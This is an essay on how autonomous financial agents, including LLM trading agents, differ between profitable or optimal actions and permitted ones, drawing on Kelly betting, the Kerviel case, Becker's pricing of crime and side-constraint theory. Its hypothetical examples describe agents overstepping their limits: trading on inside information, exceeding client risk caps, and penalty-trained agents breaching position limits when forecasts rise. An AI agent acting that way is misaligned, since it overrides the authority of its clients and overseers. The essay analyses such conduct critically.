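# Permissibility, profitability and optimality in autonomous financial agents

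## How an action can be the best available and still be forbidden

An autonomous financial agent is a computer program that makes and carries out financial decisions without a person approving each one. It may buy and sell securities, rebalance portfolios, hedge currency exposure or move cash between accounts. Much of the recent research concerns LLM agents, in which a large language model (the kind of system behind chat assistants) makes the decisions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop in which the agent takes in market information, stores what it has seen before, reasons about what to do, trades, and learns from the result. Such an agent might read a profit warning at 9:02 and send an order to sell 400 shares at 9:03.

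An autonomous financial agent is subject to securities law, the instructions of the client whose money it handles, and the risk policy of the firm that runs it. A limit is any rule from these sources that forbids some actions, and an action is permissible when every limit that applies at the moment of acting allows it. An action can therefore be forbidden even if it makes money, beats every alternative by the agent's own measure and has a 95% chance of working.

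What counts as "best" for an agent depends on its objective, which is the quantity it tries to make as large as possible. The agent pursues the objective through a policy, a rule that leads from the situation it observes to an action. "Stake 20% of wealth on any even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning" is a policy. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, give the standard form:

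$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1. In trading, the reward is often the return divided by volatility, the typical size of the price swings. A 2% return at 1% volatility scores 2, and a 3% return at 3% volatility scores 1. An agent with this objective takes the 2%, an agent that counts raw return takes the 3%, and each choice is correct for its objective. The formula doesn't specify which actions the agent is allowed to choose from, so somebody has to specify them separately.

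### Four properties that come apart

A trade can be profitable in expectation, before its outcome is known, or profitable in hindsight. A bet that wins 60% of the time at even money is profitable in expectation but still loses 40% of the time. Profitability also depends on costs, so a trade with an expected gain of 0.10% and a cost of 0.15% loses money on average. Xia and colleagues found explicit transaction costs in the reports on only 47 of the 80 trading systems in their core sample, so it is unclear whether many published profits account for costs.

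An action is optimal relative to an objective and a set of actions, and changing either can change which action is optimal, as the volatility example shows for the objective. Confidence is the probability an agent assigns, based on its evidence, to its own forecast or judgement being right. That probability can be perfectly accurate and still indicate little about what is at stake. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) illustrates this well.

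The bet in *On Kelly Betting* gains 15% of the stake with probability 0.95 and loses 95% of it with probability 0.05. A gambler who knows these odds makes their wealth grow fastest by staking two-thirds of it, but at that stake the expected maximum drawdown, the largest fall in wealth from an earlier peak, is about 90%. Capping the expected drawdown at 20% reduces the best stake to about a tenth of wealth.

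Whether an action is permissible depends on a rule and on who made it. A new client instruction or a regulator's ban on short sales can change the answer overnight, even if prices, forecasts and objectives stay the same. An action can also be profitable, optimal and backed by a confident forecast without being permissible. Suppose an agent with access to a bank's internal files finds the draft announcement of a takeover at a 40% premium. Buying the target's shares has a large expected profit, no other trade on the agent's list comes close, and the agent is nearly certain of its forecast. The law in most large markets forbids the trade because the agent would be acting on the same unpublished document that makes it so confident.

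If someone first removes every impermissible action and the agent then optimises over the rest (the admissible set), whatever it picks will be permissible. But the permission comes from the person who drew up the set, not from the optimising.

*Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (Yang and Zhai, 2025) makes a related distinction between autonomy as a capability and autonomy as a right. The capability is the knowledge and experience that let an agent decide well with little oversight. The right is the authority to commit resources and carry out decisions. Evidence that an agent forecasts well is evidence of the capability, and it may be a good reason for a client to give the agent more authority, but the agent does not have that authority until the client grants it.

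### A worked example: how much to stake

If an agent can bet repeatedly at even money and wins 60% of the time, what fraction of its wealth should it stake on each bet?

An agent that repeatedly bets at even money with a 60% chance of winning maximizes its expected wealth by staking everything each round. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, shows why maximizing expected wealth is usually a bad objective. After ten rounds, the agent's expected wealth is $1.2^{10}$, about 6.2 times what it started with, but that average comes entirely from the 0.6% of cases in which it wins all ten rounds, and in the other 99.4% it has nothing.

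The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly proposed in 1956, replaces expected wealth with the expected growth rate of wealth. For a stake of a fraction $f$, the growth rate per bet is

$$g(f) = 0.6\,\ln(1+f) + 0.4\,\ln(1-f).$$

This is largest where its slope is zero, at $f = 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so the agent should stake 20% of its current wealth each time. Its wealth will then grow at about 2% a bet and double roughly every 34 bets. This strategy is optimal in the strong sense that, with probability one, a Kelly bettor's wealth eventually exceeds that of a bettor using any essentially different strategy by a factor that grows without bound.

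The ride is rough, however. Thorp approximates the sequence of bets by a continuous process in which the logarithm of wealth drifts upwards at a rate $g$ and wanders with variance $v$. The probability that wealth ever falls to a share $x$ of its starting value is then $x^{2g/v}$. At the full Kelly stake the exponent equals 1. Staking a fraction $c$ of Kelly multiplies the growth rate by $c(2-c)$ and the variance by $c^2$, so the exponent becomes $c(2-c)/c^2$, and

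$$P(\text{wealth ever falls to } x) = x^{\,2/c\,-\,1}.$$

When $c = 1$ and $x = 0.5$, an agent that has a true edge and follows the growth-optimal policy without error has a 50% chance of losing half its client's starting money at some point.

Suppose the client also requires that the chance of ever being down to half not exceed 10%. Setting $0.5^{\,2/c-1} = 0.1$ gives $2/c - 1 = 3.32$, so $c$ is about 0.46.

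| Stake | Fraction of Kelly | Chance of ever halving | Growth compared with Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 12.5% | 75% |
| 9.3% | 0.46 | 10% | 71% |

Real bets come in steps, so the continuous formula is only an approximation. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, provide a condition that works for the steps themselves. To keep the probability of ever falling below a share $\alpha$ of the start under $\beta$, set $\lambda = \log\beta/\log\alpha$ and require the expected value of (wealth after one bet ÷ wealth before it)$^{-\lambda}$ to be at most 1. They prove that any stake that meets the condition respects the limit. Here $\lambda$ is 3.32, and the largest stake $b$ that passes solves

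$$0.6\,(1+b)^{-3.32} + 0.4\,(1-b)^{-3.32} = 1,$$

which again gives about 9.3%.

The optimal stake is 20% among all stakes and 9.3% among those the client allows, so "optimal" has no definite meaning until the set is stated. Yang and Zhai observe that constraints shrink the space of solutions, so an agent with limited autonomy may decide suboptimally. That is true when its decision is compared with the wider set, and the client here does give up 29% of growth. An agent that stakes 20% anyway has calculated correctly but has taken a risk its client had ruled out.

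In this example the best permitted action is a smaller version of the best action overall, but that is peculiar to bets with two outcomes. Busseti and colleagues simulated a case with 19 risky bets and 100 possible outcomes, allowing at most a 10% chance that wealth would ever drop below 70% of its starting value. With unrestricted Kelly bets, wealth grew at 0.062 per period but fell below the 70% floor in about 40% of runs. Scaling those bets down until they met the limit reduced the growth rate to around 0.035. Choosing new bets with the limit in place gave 0.047, because the new solution spread money over bets that the Kelly solution had neglected. In a second simulation, with a continuous range of returns, scaling down did essentially as well as choosing new bets.

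Thorp reports a real case where the set of allowed actions changed the answer even more. In 1997 a company he calls XYZ wanted the growth-optimal mix of two shares, an index fund and Treasury bills. Thorp's colleague Quaife calculated it under three borrowing rules. The table gives the fraction of wealth in each holding, and a negative figure for Treasury bills means borrowed money.

| Borrowing rule | Berkshire Hathaway | BioTime | S&P 500 fund | Treasury bills | Expected growth rate |
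|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Up to 50% margin | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.62 |
| No restriction | 6.26 | 1.18 | 12.61 | −19.04 | 2.10 |

The index fund is left out of the portfolio under both of the stricter rules but is the largest holding when borrowing is unrestricted. The company's margin requirement was 50%, so it was not allowed to hold the portfolio in the bottom row. Thorp adds that holding it would have been foolish anyway, because the calculation assumes continuous price changes, costless trading and reliable estimates. That objection is separate from the margin rule, and an agent with better estimates could answer it and still not be allowed to borrow more.

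### Where limits come from and who can waive them

Law is the source that the agent's own side controls least. A legislature or regulator makes the rule, and neither the client nor the firm can waive it unless the law lets them. Trading on inside information is illegal even if the client tells the agent to do it. Regulators can sometimes grant exemptions, and some rules allow an otherwise prohibited action if the client consents. For example, a trade that puts the firm's interest against the client's may become lawful once the client has heard the facts and agreed.

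A client's mandate sets out the purpose of the account, the instruments the agent may use and the limits on their use. The client can change it, usually in writing and in advance, but the firm cannot, however good the opportunity. The XYZ case shows how this can cost the client money. The board received the recommendation to adopt the 50% margin portfolio in August 1997, did nothing for some weeks, and then made changes of its own. By the end of March 1998 its portfolio had gained 73.5%. The recommended portfolio, left unchanged, would have gained 117.6%, a difference of $475,935. An adviser with access to the account could have earned the company that difference by buying the recommended portfolio without waiting for the board, but would have had no authority to do so.

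Firms also set their own risk limits, which a risk department, a committee or the board can relax under the firm's internal rules. The person or program trading under a limit normally has no say in it. Many of these limits cap value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only in a stated small share of cases. For example, if 100 equally likely trading days are ranked from best to worst, and the 95th brings a loss of €1 million and the last five bring losses of €2, €3, €4, €6 and €10 million, the one-day value at risk at the 95% level is €1 million. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the cases beyond that point, here €5 million. If the worst day cost €50 million instead of €10 million, value at risk would stay at €1 million, but conditional value at risk would rise to €13 million.

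The choice between value at risk and conditional value at risk can decide whether an action is permissible. The bet in *On Kelly Betting* wins 95% of the time, so value at risk at the 95% level shows no loss, while conditional value at risk at the same level is 95% of the stake. A firm that caps value at risk would allow the bet at almost any size, but a firm that caps conditional value at risk would reject it at a much smaller size, even though the bet, the odds and the agent's confidence are the same.

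These sources apply together. Suppose an agent wants to buy €5 million of a company's bonds, which have just lost their investment-grade rating. The client's mandate allows only investment-grade debt, and the firm caps exposure to any one issuer at €3 million. For the purchase to be permissible, the client would have to allow the lower rating and the risk committee would have to raise the cap to €5 million. If the agent holds unpublished information about the issuer, the purchase is forbidden even with both approvals.

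### A breach that was in profit

Jérôme Kerviel traded turbo warrants, a kind of leveraged product, on the Delta One desk of the French bank Société Générale. *Mission Green* (2008), the summary report of an investigation by the bank's inspection department, describes what he did. His desk had a risk limit of €125 million on its net position. During 2007 he built up a short position in stock-index futures, a bet on falling prices, that reached €28 billion at the end of June. He closed it in August and built another, which stood at €30 billion at the end of October, 240 times the limit for the whole desk. He closed that one in November.

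Both made money. The inspectors put his hidden profit at 31 December 2007 at €1,487 million, about 35 times the €43 million he declared for the year. He put much of his effort into concealing gains, because a profit of that size would have revealed the positions, since nobody could have earned it within the limit. For example, on 1 March 2007 he entered a fictitious purchase of 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and a fictitious sale of the same number at €53, which produced a false loss of €22.7 million to offset real profits. The inspectors counted 115 such pairs, along with 947 invented trades that masked the positions and the unrealised earnings on them.

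Between 2 and 18 January 2008, Kerviel bought index futures worth €49 billion. The bank discovered the position on 20 January and sold it over the next three days at a loss of €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the 2007 profit.

The positions were unauthorised even while they were profitable. If the bank had uncovered everything on 31 December, it would have found a gain of about €1.5 billion, along with the same broken limit, false entries and lack of permission. The January trade involved the same kind of breach, with a larger position and a market that moved the other way.

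The case could depend on whether anyone had given Kerviel permission. His manager had tolerated smaller positions that he opened and closed within the day, although they were outside his assignment. The manager may have set bounds on such trading, but Société Générale's inspectors found no formal record of any. The bank distinguishes any such bounds from the market-risk limits that its risk department set, and the manager's tolerance of the smaller trades could not raise the desk's limit. The inspectors also concluded that none of Kerviel's superiors knew the size of his positions, though this is the bank's own account and it had an interest in that conclusion. If someone with authority over the limit had known and agreed, the trades would have been reckless but authorised, whether or not they made a profit.

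### Three views of what a limit is

People who accept all this can still disagree about what a limit is. On one view, breaking a limit counts against an action, but a large enough gain can outweigh it. On a second view, a limit removes actions from the agent's choices before any weighing begins. On a third, a limit is a term of the agent's delegated authority. The client or firm has handed over some decisions and kept others, including any decision to go beyond the limit.

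The mathematics of the Kelly example fits more than one of these. Busseti and colleagues point out two uses for their parameter $\lambda$. A user can derive it from a drawdown limit, which guarantees that the resulting bets stay within the limit, or adjust it to trade growth against risk. The same equation acts as a boundary in the first use and as something close to a penalty on risk in the second. Neither use settles who may choose $\lambda$.

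The views differ on whether a reward function can express a prohibition at all, and on whether a confident forecast of profit is ever a reason to cross a limit, given that the forecasts an agent picks as its best tend to be too high. They also differ on what an agent should do when its limits conflict or every remaining option breaches one. These disagreements affect whether a designer should train an agent to respect its limits, add an external check that can reject its orders, or make it stop and ask.

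## The view that a limit is a price

If a limit is a price, an agent considering a breach should compare the cost with the gain. The best-known argument for thinking about law this way comes from the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) observes that modern states restrict activities ranging from murder and burglary to jaywalking and collusion between businesses. It proposes to analyse all of them with the theory economists use for any other choice.

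In Becker's model, a potential offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected punishment $pf$, where $p$ is the probability of conviction and $f$ is the fine. Suppose an offence does €100,000 of harm and the authorities convict one offender in four. A fine of €400,000 then makes the expected punishment equal to the harm. A firm that would gain €80,000 from the offence obeys the law, while one that would gain €150,000 breaks it. If the offender's gain counts as part of society's, as it does for Becker, the second firm's offence leaves society €50,000 better off. Enforcement also costs money, so there is an optimal amount of crime that minimises society's total loss (Fleury, 2019, *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*).

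Becker was advising the people who set punishments. His model predicts that a firm will offend when the gain exceeds $pf$, but it doesn't follow that the firm may. Easterbrook and Fischel (1982) made that further claim in *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers*, an article about companies that fight off a takeover by suing the bidder under antitrust law. They argued that managers aren't free to pursue their own ideas of the public interest at their investors' expense, and added in a footnote that managers may, and should, "violate the rules when it is profitable to do so". Their reason was that the penalty Congress attaches to a rule measures how much it wants firms to sacrifice to comply. They limited the claim to economic regulation and excluded laws against violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves, so it presumably covers a late regulatory filing but not fraud.

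In the hostile commentary *Rotten to the Core*, Mokhiber reads them more broadly and illustrates the view with a courier's truck that double-parks to make a delivery. The example helps the defence, because many people would accept a courier double-parking and paying its tickets, and a city that wanted to stop it could raise the fine.

Prices also work well when complying costs some people far more than others. Suppose two funds each hold €10 million too much of an illiquid bond at the end of the year. Selling the excess would cost one fund €5,000 and the other €200,000. A ban would make both sell, while a charge of €50,000 would make the first sell and let the second pay and wait. The charge is better overall if the delay does less than €200,000 of harm.

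### What a position cap costs

The mathematics of constrained optimisation attaches a price to every limit, including limits that nobody meant as prices. Take an agent that divides €100 million between a share fund and Treasury bills. The fund has an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and the bills pay 3% without risk. The agent maximises expected return minus variance, so if it puts a fraction $w$ into shares, its objective is

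$$U(w) = 0.08w + 0.03(1-w) - 0.04w^2.$$

The slope of this function is $0.05 - 0.08w$, which reaches zero at $w = 0.625$. Left alone, the agent puts 62.5% into shares. Now the risk department caps shares at 40%. To solve the problem with the cap, mathematicians use the Lagrangian, which subtracts a charge $\mu$ for each unit by which the position exceeds the cap:

$$L(w,\mu) = U(w) - \mu\,(w - 0.4), \qquad \mu \ge 0.$$

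At the solution, the charge $\mu$ is just high enough that the agent chooses to stop at the 40% cap. It therefore equals the slope of $U$ at $w = 0.4$, which is $0.05 - 0.032 = 0.018$. If the cap were 70%, the agent would stop at 62.5% without a charge, so $\mu$ would be zero.

The Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ is the gain in the objective from loosening the limit by one unit. Economists call it the shadow price of the limit. Here, room for another €1 million of shares would be worth about €18,000 a year, after allowing for risk. A risk manager can compare this with what the extra million would cost the firm elsewhere, for example in reserves it must hold against losses. If that cost is €10,000, the cap is too tight, and the manager should raise it to 50%, where the shadow price has fallen to €10,000. If the cost is €25,000, the manager should lower the cap to about 31%.

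The shadow price is accurate only near the current cap. Multiplying €18,000 per million by the 22.5 million the agent would add without the cap gives €405,000, but the cap costs only €202,500 a year, because each extra million is worth less than the one before. Thorp's figures for XYZ measure the same thing more crudely, since they compare whole borrowing rules rather than the effect of one more unit of borrowing.

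The €18,000 is useful to whoever has the authority to move the cap, but it does not mean the agent may pay that rate to exceed the cap.

### Why engineers like penalties

A designer can also remove the cap and keep only the charge. The charge is then a penalty, an amount subtracted from the agent's objective when the agent exceeds the limit. If the agent learns by trial and error, the designer subtracts the penalty from its reward at each step.

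Penalties make training easier. A neural network learns through many small adjustments, each in a direction that improves its score, so it helps if the score changes gradually. A rule that rejects every position above 40% treats 41% and 90% alike, which gives the network no indication of which way to move. A penalty that grows with the excess shows the direction and lets the designer treat small overruns leniently. Because the penalty is in the same units as the return, a committee can also see how many euros of profit the agent will require before it exceeds the cap by a million.

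The difficulty is choosing the size of the penalty. The table shows how much the agent in the example puts in shares under different penalties, first with its forecast of 8% for shares and then with a forecast of 12%. The agent can't borrow, so 100% is its maximum.

| Yearly penalty for exceeding 40% in shares | Position at an 8% forecast | Position at a 12% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 100% |
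| €10,000 per €1 million over | 50% | 100% |
| €18,000 per €1 million over | 40% | 90% |
| €58,000 per €1 million over | 40% | 40% |
| €50,000 × (excess in € millions)² | 40.2% | 40.6% |

The €18,000 penalty reproduces the cap exactly until the agent's forecast becomes more optimistic. The agent then more than doubles its position, whereas a cap would have held under either forecast. The squared penalty in the last row keeps the breach much smaller because it rises steeply, but it always allows a small one because going over the limit by a few euros adds almost nothing to the penalty.

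One remedy is for the designer's program to adjust the charge after each round, raising it if the position was over 40% and lowering it if the position was under. In the example with the 12% forecast, the charge starts at €18,000 and changes by €1,000 for every percentage point between the position and 40%. The agent's position goes from 90% to 27.5%, then 43.1%, then 39.2%, and settles at 40% as the charge approaches €58,000. The agent breaks the cap along the way, which may not matter in a simulation but does in a live account. The charge is also now derived from the limit, so someone had to choose 40% first, for reasons that are not part of the charge.

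### Prohibitions as rankings of outcomes

Philosophers have a more general version of the price view, which they call consequentializing. Consequentialism is the theory that an act is right when no available alternative has a better outcome. It seems to conflict with moralities that forbid some acts whatever the outcome, such as a flat ban on lying. James Dreier, in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), and Douglas Portmore, in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007), argue that the conflict is smaller than it looks. For any theory of what is permissible, if we rank the outcomes of permissible acts above the outcomes of forbidden ones, then telling an agent to bring about the best outcome it can gives it the same instructions as the original theory.

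We can count the act itself as part of the outcome. For the agent that finds the draft takeover announcement, one outcome is a large profit from trading on inside information, and another is no profit and no such trade. We can rank the second higher.

Cases are harder when a prohibition applies to each agent separately. Suppose an agent must not breach its own mandate, even to prevent two other agents from breaching theirs. If everyone shares a single ranking that treats all breaches as equally bad, one breach ranks as better than two, so the forbidden act ranks above compliance. Dreier and Portmore therefore allow each agent its own ranking, in which a breach by that agent is worse than two by others.

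Campbell Brown, in *Consequentialize This* (2011), argues that this concession gives up what made the theory consequentialist, the claim that everyone should promote the same good. He breaks consequentialism into three conditions and shows that each excludes some moral theories. The first, agent neutrality, rules out separate rankings for separate agents. The second rules out moral dilemmas, because a theory on which every available act is wrong can't be restated as an instruction to choose the best act when at least one act always ranks highest. The third, dominance, requires roughly that the theory's verdicts in different choices be consistent with a single ranking.

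Some investment rules don't fit any ranking of the amounts an agent could buy. One example is "buy as much as you can, but never the largest amount on offer". An agent following this rule buys €1 million when offered €1 million or €2 million, but buys €2 million when €3 million is also on offer. No ranking of the three amounts produces both choices. A consequentializer can answer that buying €2 million when that is the most on offer is a different outcome from buying €2 million when more is on offer. A ranking that separates these outcomes can produce both choices. But we have to know the rule already to write that ranking, so the ranking no longer explains anything about the rule.

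Even where consequentializing succeeds, it supports much less than Becker's view does. A price has a rate of exchange, so some profit is always large enough to pay it. A ranking can put every breach below every alternative that isn't a breach, however much money is involved. Someone who accepts Dreier's and Portmore's argument can still think that no gain would justify insider trading. (Whether the numerical rewards used to train agents can reproduce such a ranking is a separate mathematical question.)

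### Prices and sanctions

*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) distinguishes paying for something permitted from being punished for something forbidden. A motorway toll is a price and a fine for running a red light is a sanction, even if the two cost the same. Cooter argues that they also affect behaviour differently. According to Living Economics, an educational site that summarises the article, a person's costs jump when they enter the forbidden zone, while a price creates no such jump.

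The portfolio example shows why the jump matters. Suppose the firm charges €500,000 for any breach of the 40% cap, however small. With the 8% forecast, the agent can gain at most €202,500 by exceeding the cap, so it stays at 40%. It would do the same if the firm had misjudged and charged only €250,000. But if the firm charges for each million over the cap and sets the rate at €9,000 instead of €18,000, the agent goes to about 51%. This fits Cooter's advice that lawmakers should use sanctions when they know what behaviour they want but are unsure how much harm each departure does, and prices when they can measure the harm but don't know the right level of the activity.

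Some risk limits seem better treated as prices and others as prohibitions. A bank usually has a fair idea of what an extra million of ordinary market exposure costs it, so it makes sense to charge for that exposure. It has much less idea of the harm done by a trader who falsifies records, but it knows it wants no falsification at all, so a prohibition makes more sense.

A defender of the price view can reply that a jump is only an unusual price schedule, and this is right about the behaviour of an agent that maximises a fixed objective. With the 12% forecast, moving everything into shares is worth about €2.04 million a year more than staying at the cap, so the agent pays the €500,000 and does it. But the schedule doesn't show whether the agent has bought something or done something wrong, and people treat the two differently. A driver is a good customer if they pay the same toll every day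 but may lose their licence if they run the same red light every day.

### When a fine increased the behaviour

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested the effect of adding a small fine to a rule that had none. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents were late a teacher had to stay with the children. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of week 5, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four continued without one. At the start of week 17, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

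For comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and a parking fine was 75 shekels. The table shows the average weekly number of late arrivals per centre.

| Weeks | Centres with the fine | Centres without |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 5–16, whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

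Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. The rise was statistically significant, and the centres without a fine had no significant trend in lateness.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that they can't distinguish between them with their data. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The contract had never specified what would happen to parents who were often late, and they may have feared something serious, such as losing their place. The fine showed them that 10 shekels was the worst they had to expect. The second is that the fine changed which norm parents applied. They had seen the teacher who stayed late as doing them a kindness, which they shouldn't exploit. After the fine was introduced, they saw a service with a price and bought as much of it as they wanted. They went on treating it as a service after the fine was removed.

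The first explanation fits the price view well, because on that explanation parents had overestimated the price of lateness, then learned the true price and adjusted. The second is a problem for the price view, because it implies that putting a price on breaking a rule can destroy another reason people had for following it. Gneezy and Rustichini grant that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. A French city that fined late parents reported the opposite of the Haifa result after a year, but its fines rose with the delay and the parents' income, it gave the burden on staff as the reason for them, and it could exclude children as a last resort. The Haifa finding is therefore evidence about small flat fines under vague contracts, and doesn't show that fines in general backfire.

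A fine can displace the sense of obligation felt by the traders and managers who configure an agent, even though an agent that maximises a fixed objective has no such sense itself. If a firm replaces "don't exceed the cap" with a charge for exceeding it, these people may reasonably conclude that exceeding the cap is now an option.

### Companies that break the law for profit

American company law contains a direct answer to Easterbrook and Fischel. Massey Energy was a coal company whose Upper Big Branch mine exploded in April 2010, killing 29 miners. Two years earlier, it had pleaded guilty to criminal safety charges over a fire that killed two others, and had agreed to pay $4.5 million. It had also paid $20 million to settle claims that it had violated its water permits some 4,500 times. Shareholders sued the directors and officers for failing to make the company obey the law, and then asked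 the Delaware Court of Chancery to block the company's sale, which put their claims at risk.

Strine (2011), in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, refused to block the sale but also discussed the claims. He wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". The state's statute lets companies pursue profit in many ways, but only through lawful business and lawful acts. A director who knowingly has the company break the law for profit is therefore disloyal to the company. Strine cited earlier decisions to the same effect, including *Metro Communication* (2004), a case about alleged bribes for government permits, where the court held that a director's belief that the illegal activity will be profitable is no defence. Directors who dislike a law can lobby to change it, but until it changes they must try in good faith to comply.

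The ruling was preliminary. Strine thought the claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss, but stressed that a trial might clear the directors. The case never went to trial. According to Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative and Class Action Litig* (2017), the court later dismissed it because the shareholders had lost standing to sue on the company's behalf when the sale closed. The rule may also depend on where a company is registered. Allen Matkins' *What Vice Chancellor Strine Got Wrong In Massey Energy Co* disputes the opinion and discusses an essay by the law professor William Moon, who describes Nevada and the Cayman Islands as havens for corporate lawbreaking.

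The Delaware rule covers any law the company has to obey, so Easterbrook and Fischel would gain little by setting Massey aside as a case about deaths rather than economic regulation. Their position is also not the usual one among people who favour profit. Open Casebook's *Illegality* (2024) quotes Milton Friedman, probably the most famous of them, as requiring businesses to follow the basic rules of society, in law and in ethical custom.

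### Is the price just wrong?

The obvious reply to the day-care study and to Massey is that the prices were set too low. The ten-shekel fine was less than the cost of a babysitter, and Massey's fines were evidently too small to change how it ran its mines. Suppose a breach does €1 million of harm, the fine is €1 million, and regulators catch one breach in ten. A firm that would gain €300,000 faces an expected fine of only €100,000, so it breaks the rule, at a net loss to society of €700,000. A fine of €10 million would raise the expected fine to €1 million and deter the firm.

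There is good evidence that real sanctions go wrong in this way. *Profitable Misconduct* (2026), a theoretical analysis of company penalties, finds that discounts for firms that report themselves or set up compliance programmes can increase social harm by making misconduct more profitable. Armour, Gordon and Min add in *Short-Changing Compliance* that penalties aimed at firms overlook the incentives of the managers who make the decisions. The same could happen with a trading agent, because a fine that its operator pays doesn't affect the agent's choices unless someone puts it into the agent's objective.

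Setting the right price is harder than the reply suggests. Dhami, an economist at Leicester, quotes a passage in which Becker reasons that if offenders respond only to the expected fine $pf$, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and make the fine enormous. Carr-Hill and Stern, in *Theory and estimation in models of crime and its social control*, show that if fines cost nothing to impose, Becker's model has no finite optimum, since a higher fine with fewer police is always an improvement. They suggest that explaining actual penalties requires the idea of retribution, which isn't part of a price. David Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, partly answers this by arguing that heavier punishment usually is more expensive, because the state has to move from fines to prison. Bankruptcy causes a similar problem in finance. A fund with €2 million can't pay a €10 million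 fine, so at a one-in-ten chance of conviction its expected fine is at most €200,000, and it would commit the €300,000 breach.

If a regulator solved all this and found the correct price, I can't see what would be left of the objection in the day-care case, at least on the information explanation. The Delaware rule is different, because directors who knowingly break the law are disloyal even if the company pays every fine in full and still makes money. A defender of the price view can count the directors' personal liability as a further cost and raise it until no profit would justify breaking the law. The directors would then obey, but the penalty would no longer work as a price, because it would never make sense to break the law and pay it.

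## The view that a limit is a boundary on the available actions

On the boundary view, limits determine which actions an agent may choose from, and the agent then looks for the most valuable action among them. A penalty so large that no profit could outweigh it leaves the agent with the same choices as removing the forbidden actions would.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave this idea its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that other people's rights are side constraints, which restrict how a person may pursue their goals but aren't goals themselves. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) retells his example of a mob that will violate many people's rights unless someone violates the rights of one innocent person to stop it. Someone who aimed to minimize violations would sacrifice the innocent person. The University of Virginia's lecture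 slides *Nozick on Rights* (2019) explain that Nozick's view rules this out, because nobody may break a side constraint to achieve a goal, even the goal of reducing violations overall.

### One breach today or two tomorrow

Suppose three agents manage cash for three subsidiaries of a company, and each must keep at least €10 million on deposit. Agent A has exactly €10 million. It learns that agents B and C will pay suppliers tomorrow and drop to €9.5 million each. If A sends each of them €500,000 today, A will drop to €9 million, while B and C will end tomorrow at €10 million. The total shortfall is €1 million either way, but the transfers reduce the number of breaches from two to one.

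An agent that aims to minimise breaches would send the money, but one that treats its own floor as a side constraint would not. The second agent could still warn B, C and the company's treasurer. If A had €11 million, it could make both transfers because it would still have €10 million.

Nozick's reason for side constraints doesn't apply to this case. He thought that "there is no justified sacrifice of some of us for others" (quoted in notes from Pomona College), but letting a deposit fall to €9 million doesn't sacrifice anyone. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* may not justify side constraints even for persons. *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) finds no sustained justification of them in the book and supplies one, namely that people may refuse to sacrifice themselves for the best overall outcome and others may not override that refusal.

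Financial limits can have the structure of a side constraint, but using that structure in finance needs its own justification. One reason is that A's argument for the transfer depends on a forecast of what B and C will do. If B and C postpone their payments, A has caused the only breach. Another is that the treasurer can see all three accounts and may know of a credit line that A doesn't know about.

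### The admissible set

The boundary view has a simple formal version. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, proposes what he calls a Right-to-Act protocol, in which a program tests each action against a list of conditions $C_1, \dots, C_n$ before the action takes effect. Each condition returns 1 if the action $a$ meets it and 0 if not. The admissible set contains the actions that meet them all:

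$$F = \{a : C_i(a) = 1 \text{ for every } i\}.$$

The agent's rule is to choose the action $a$ in $F$ with the largest $V(a)$, where $V(a)$ is the action's value by the agent's own objective. The table applies this rule to an agent with a €100 million account and three conditions.

| Order | Expected gain | Allowed instrument | Issuer at most 5% of account | No inside information | In $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
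| €3 million of a takeover target's shares | €900,000 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| €6 million of a corporate bond | €80,000 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| €4 million of the same bond | €50,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leave the money in cash | €5,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent buys €4 million of the bond. It never compares the €900,000 it could gain from insider trading with anything, so it doesn't decide that the gain is too small to justify it.

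A rule is non-compensatory if success on other conditions can't make up for one that has failed. The proof that this rule is non-compensatory takes two lines:

1. Suppose that $C_k(a) = 0$ for some condition $k$. By the definition of $F$, the action $a$ is not in $F$.
2. The agent chooses only from $F$, so it does not choose $a$, whatever the value of $V(a)$ and however many other conditions $a$ meets.

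Lavi compares the rule with a scoring system, which adds up weighted signals and allows an action if the total reaches a threshold $\theta$. For example, a system might have four signals between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 0.25, and a threshold of 0.7. An order that scores 0 on one required condition and 1 on the other three gets 0.75 and is allowed. Lavi concludes that no choice of weights can guarantee that every required condition holds, unless the designer turns the score into a hard constraint.

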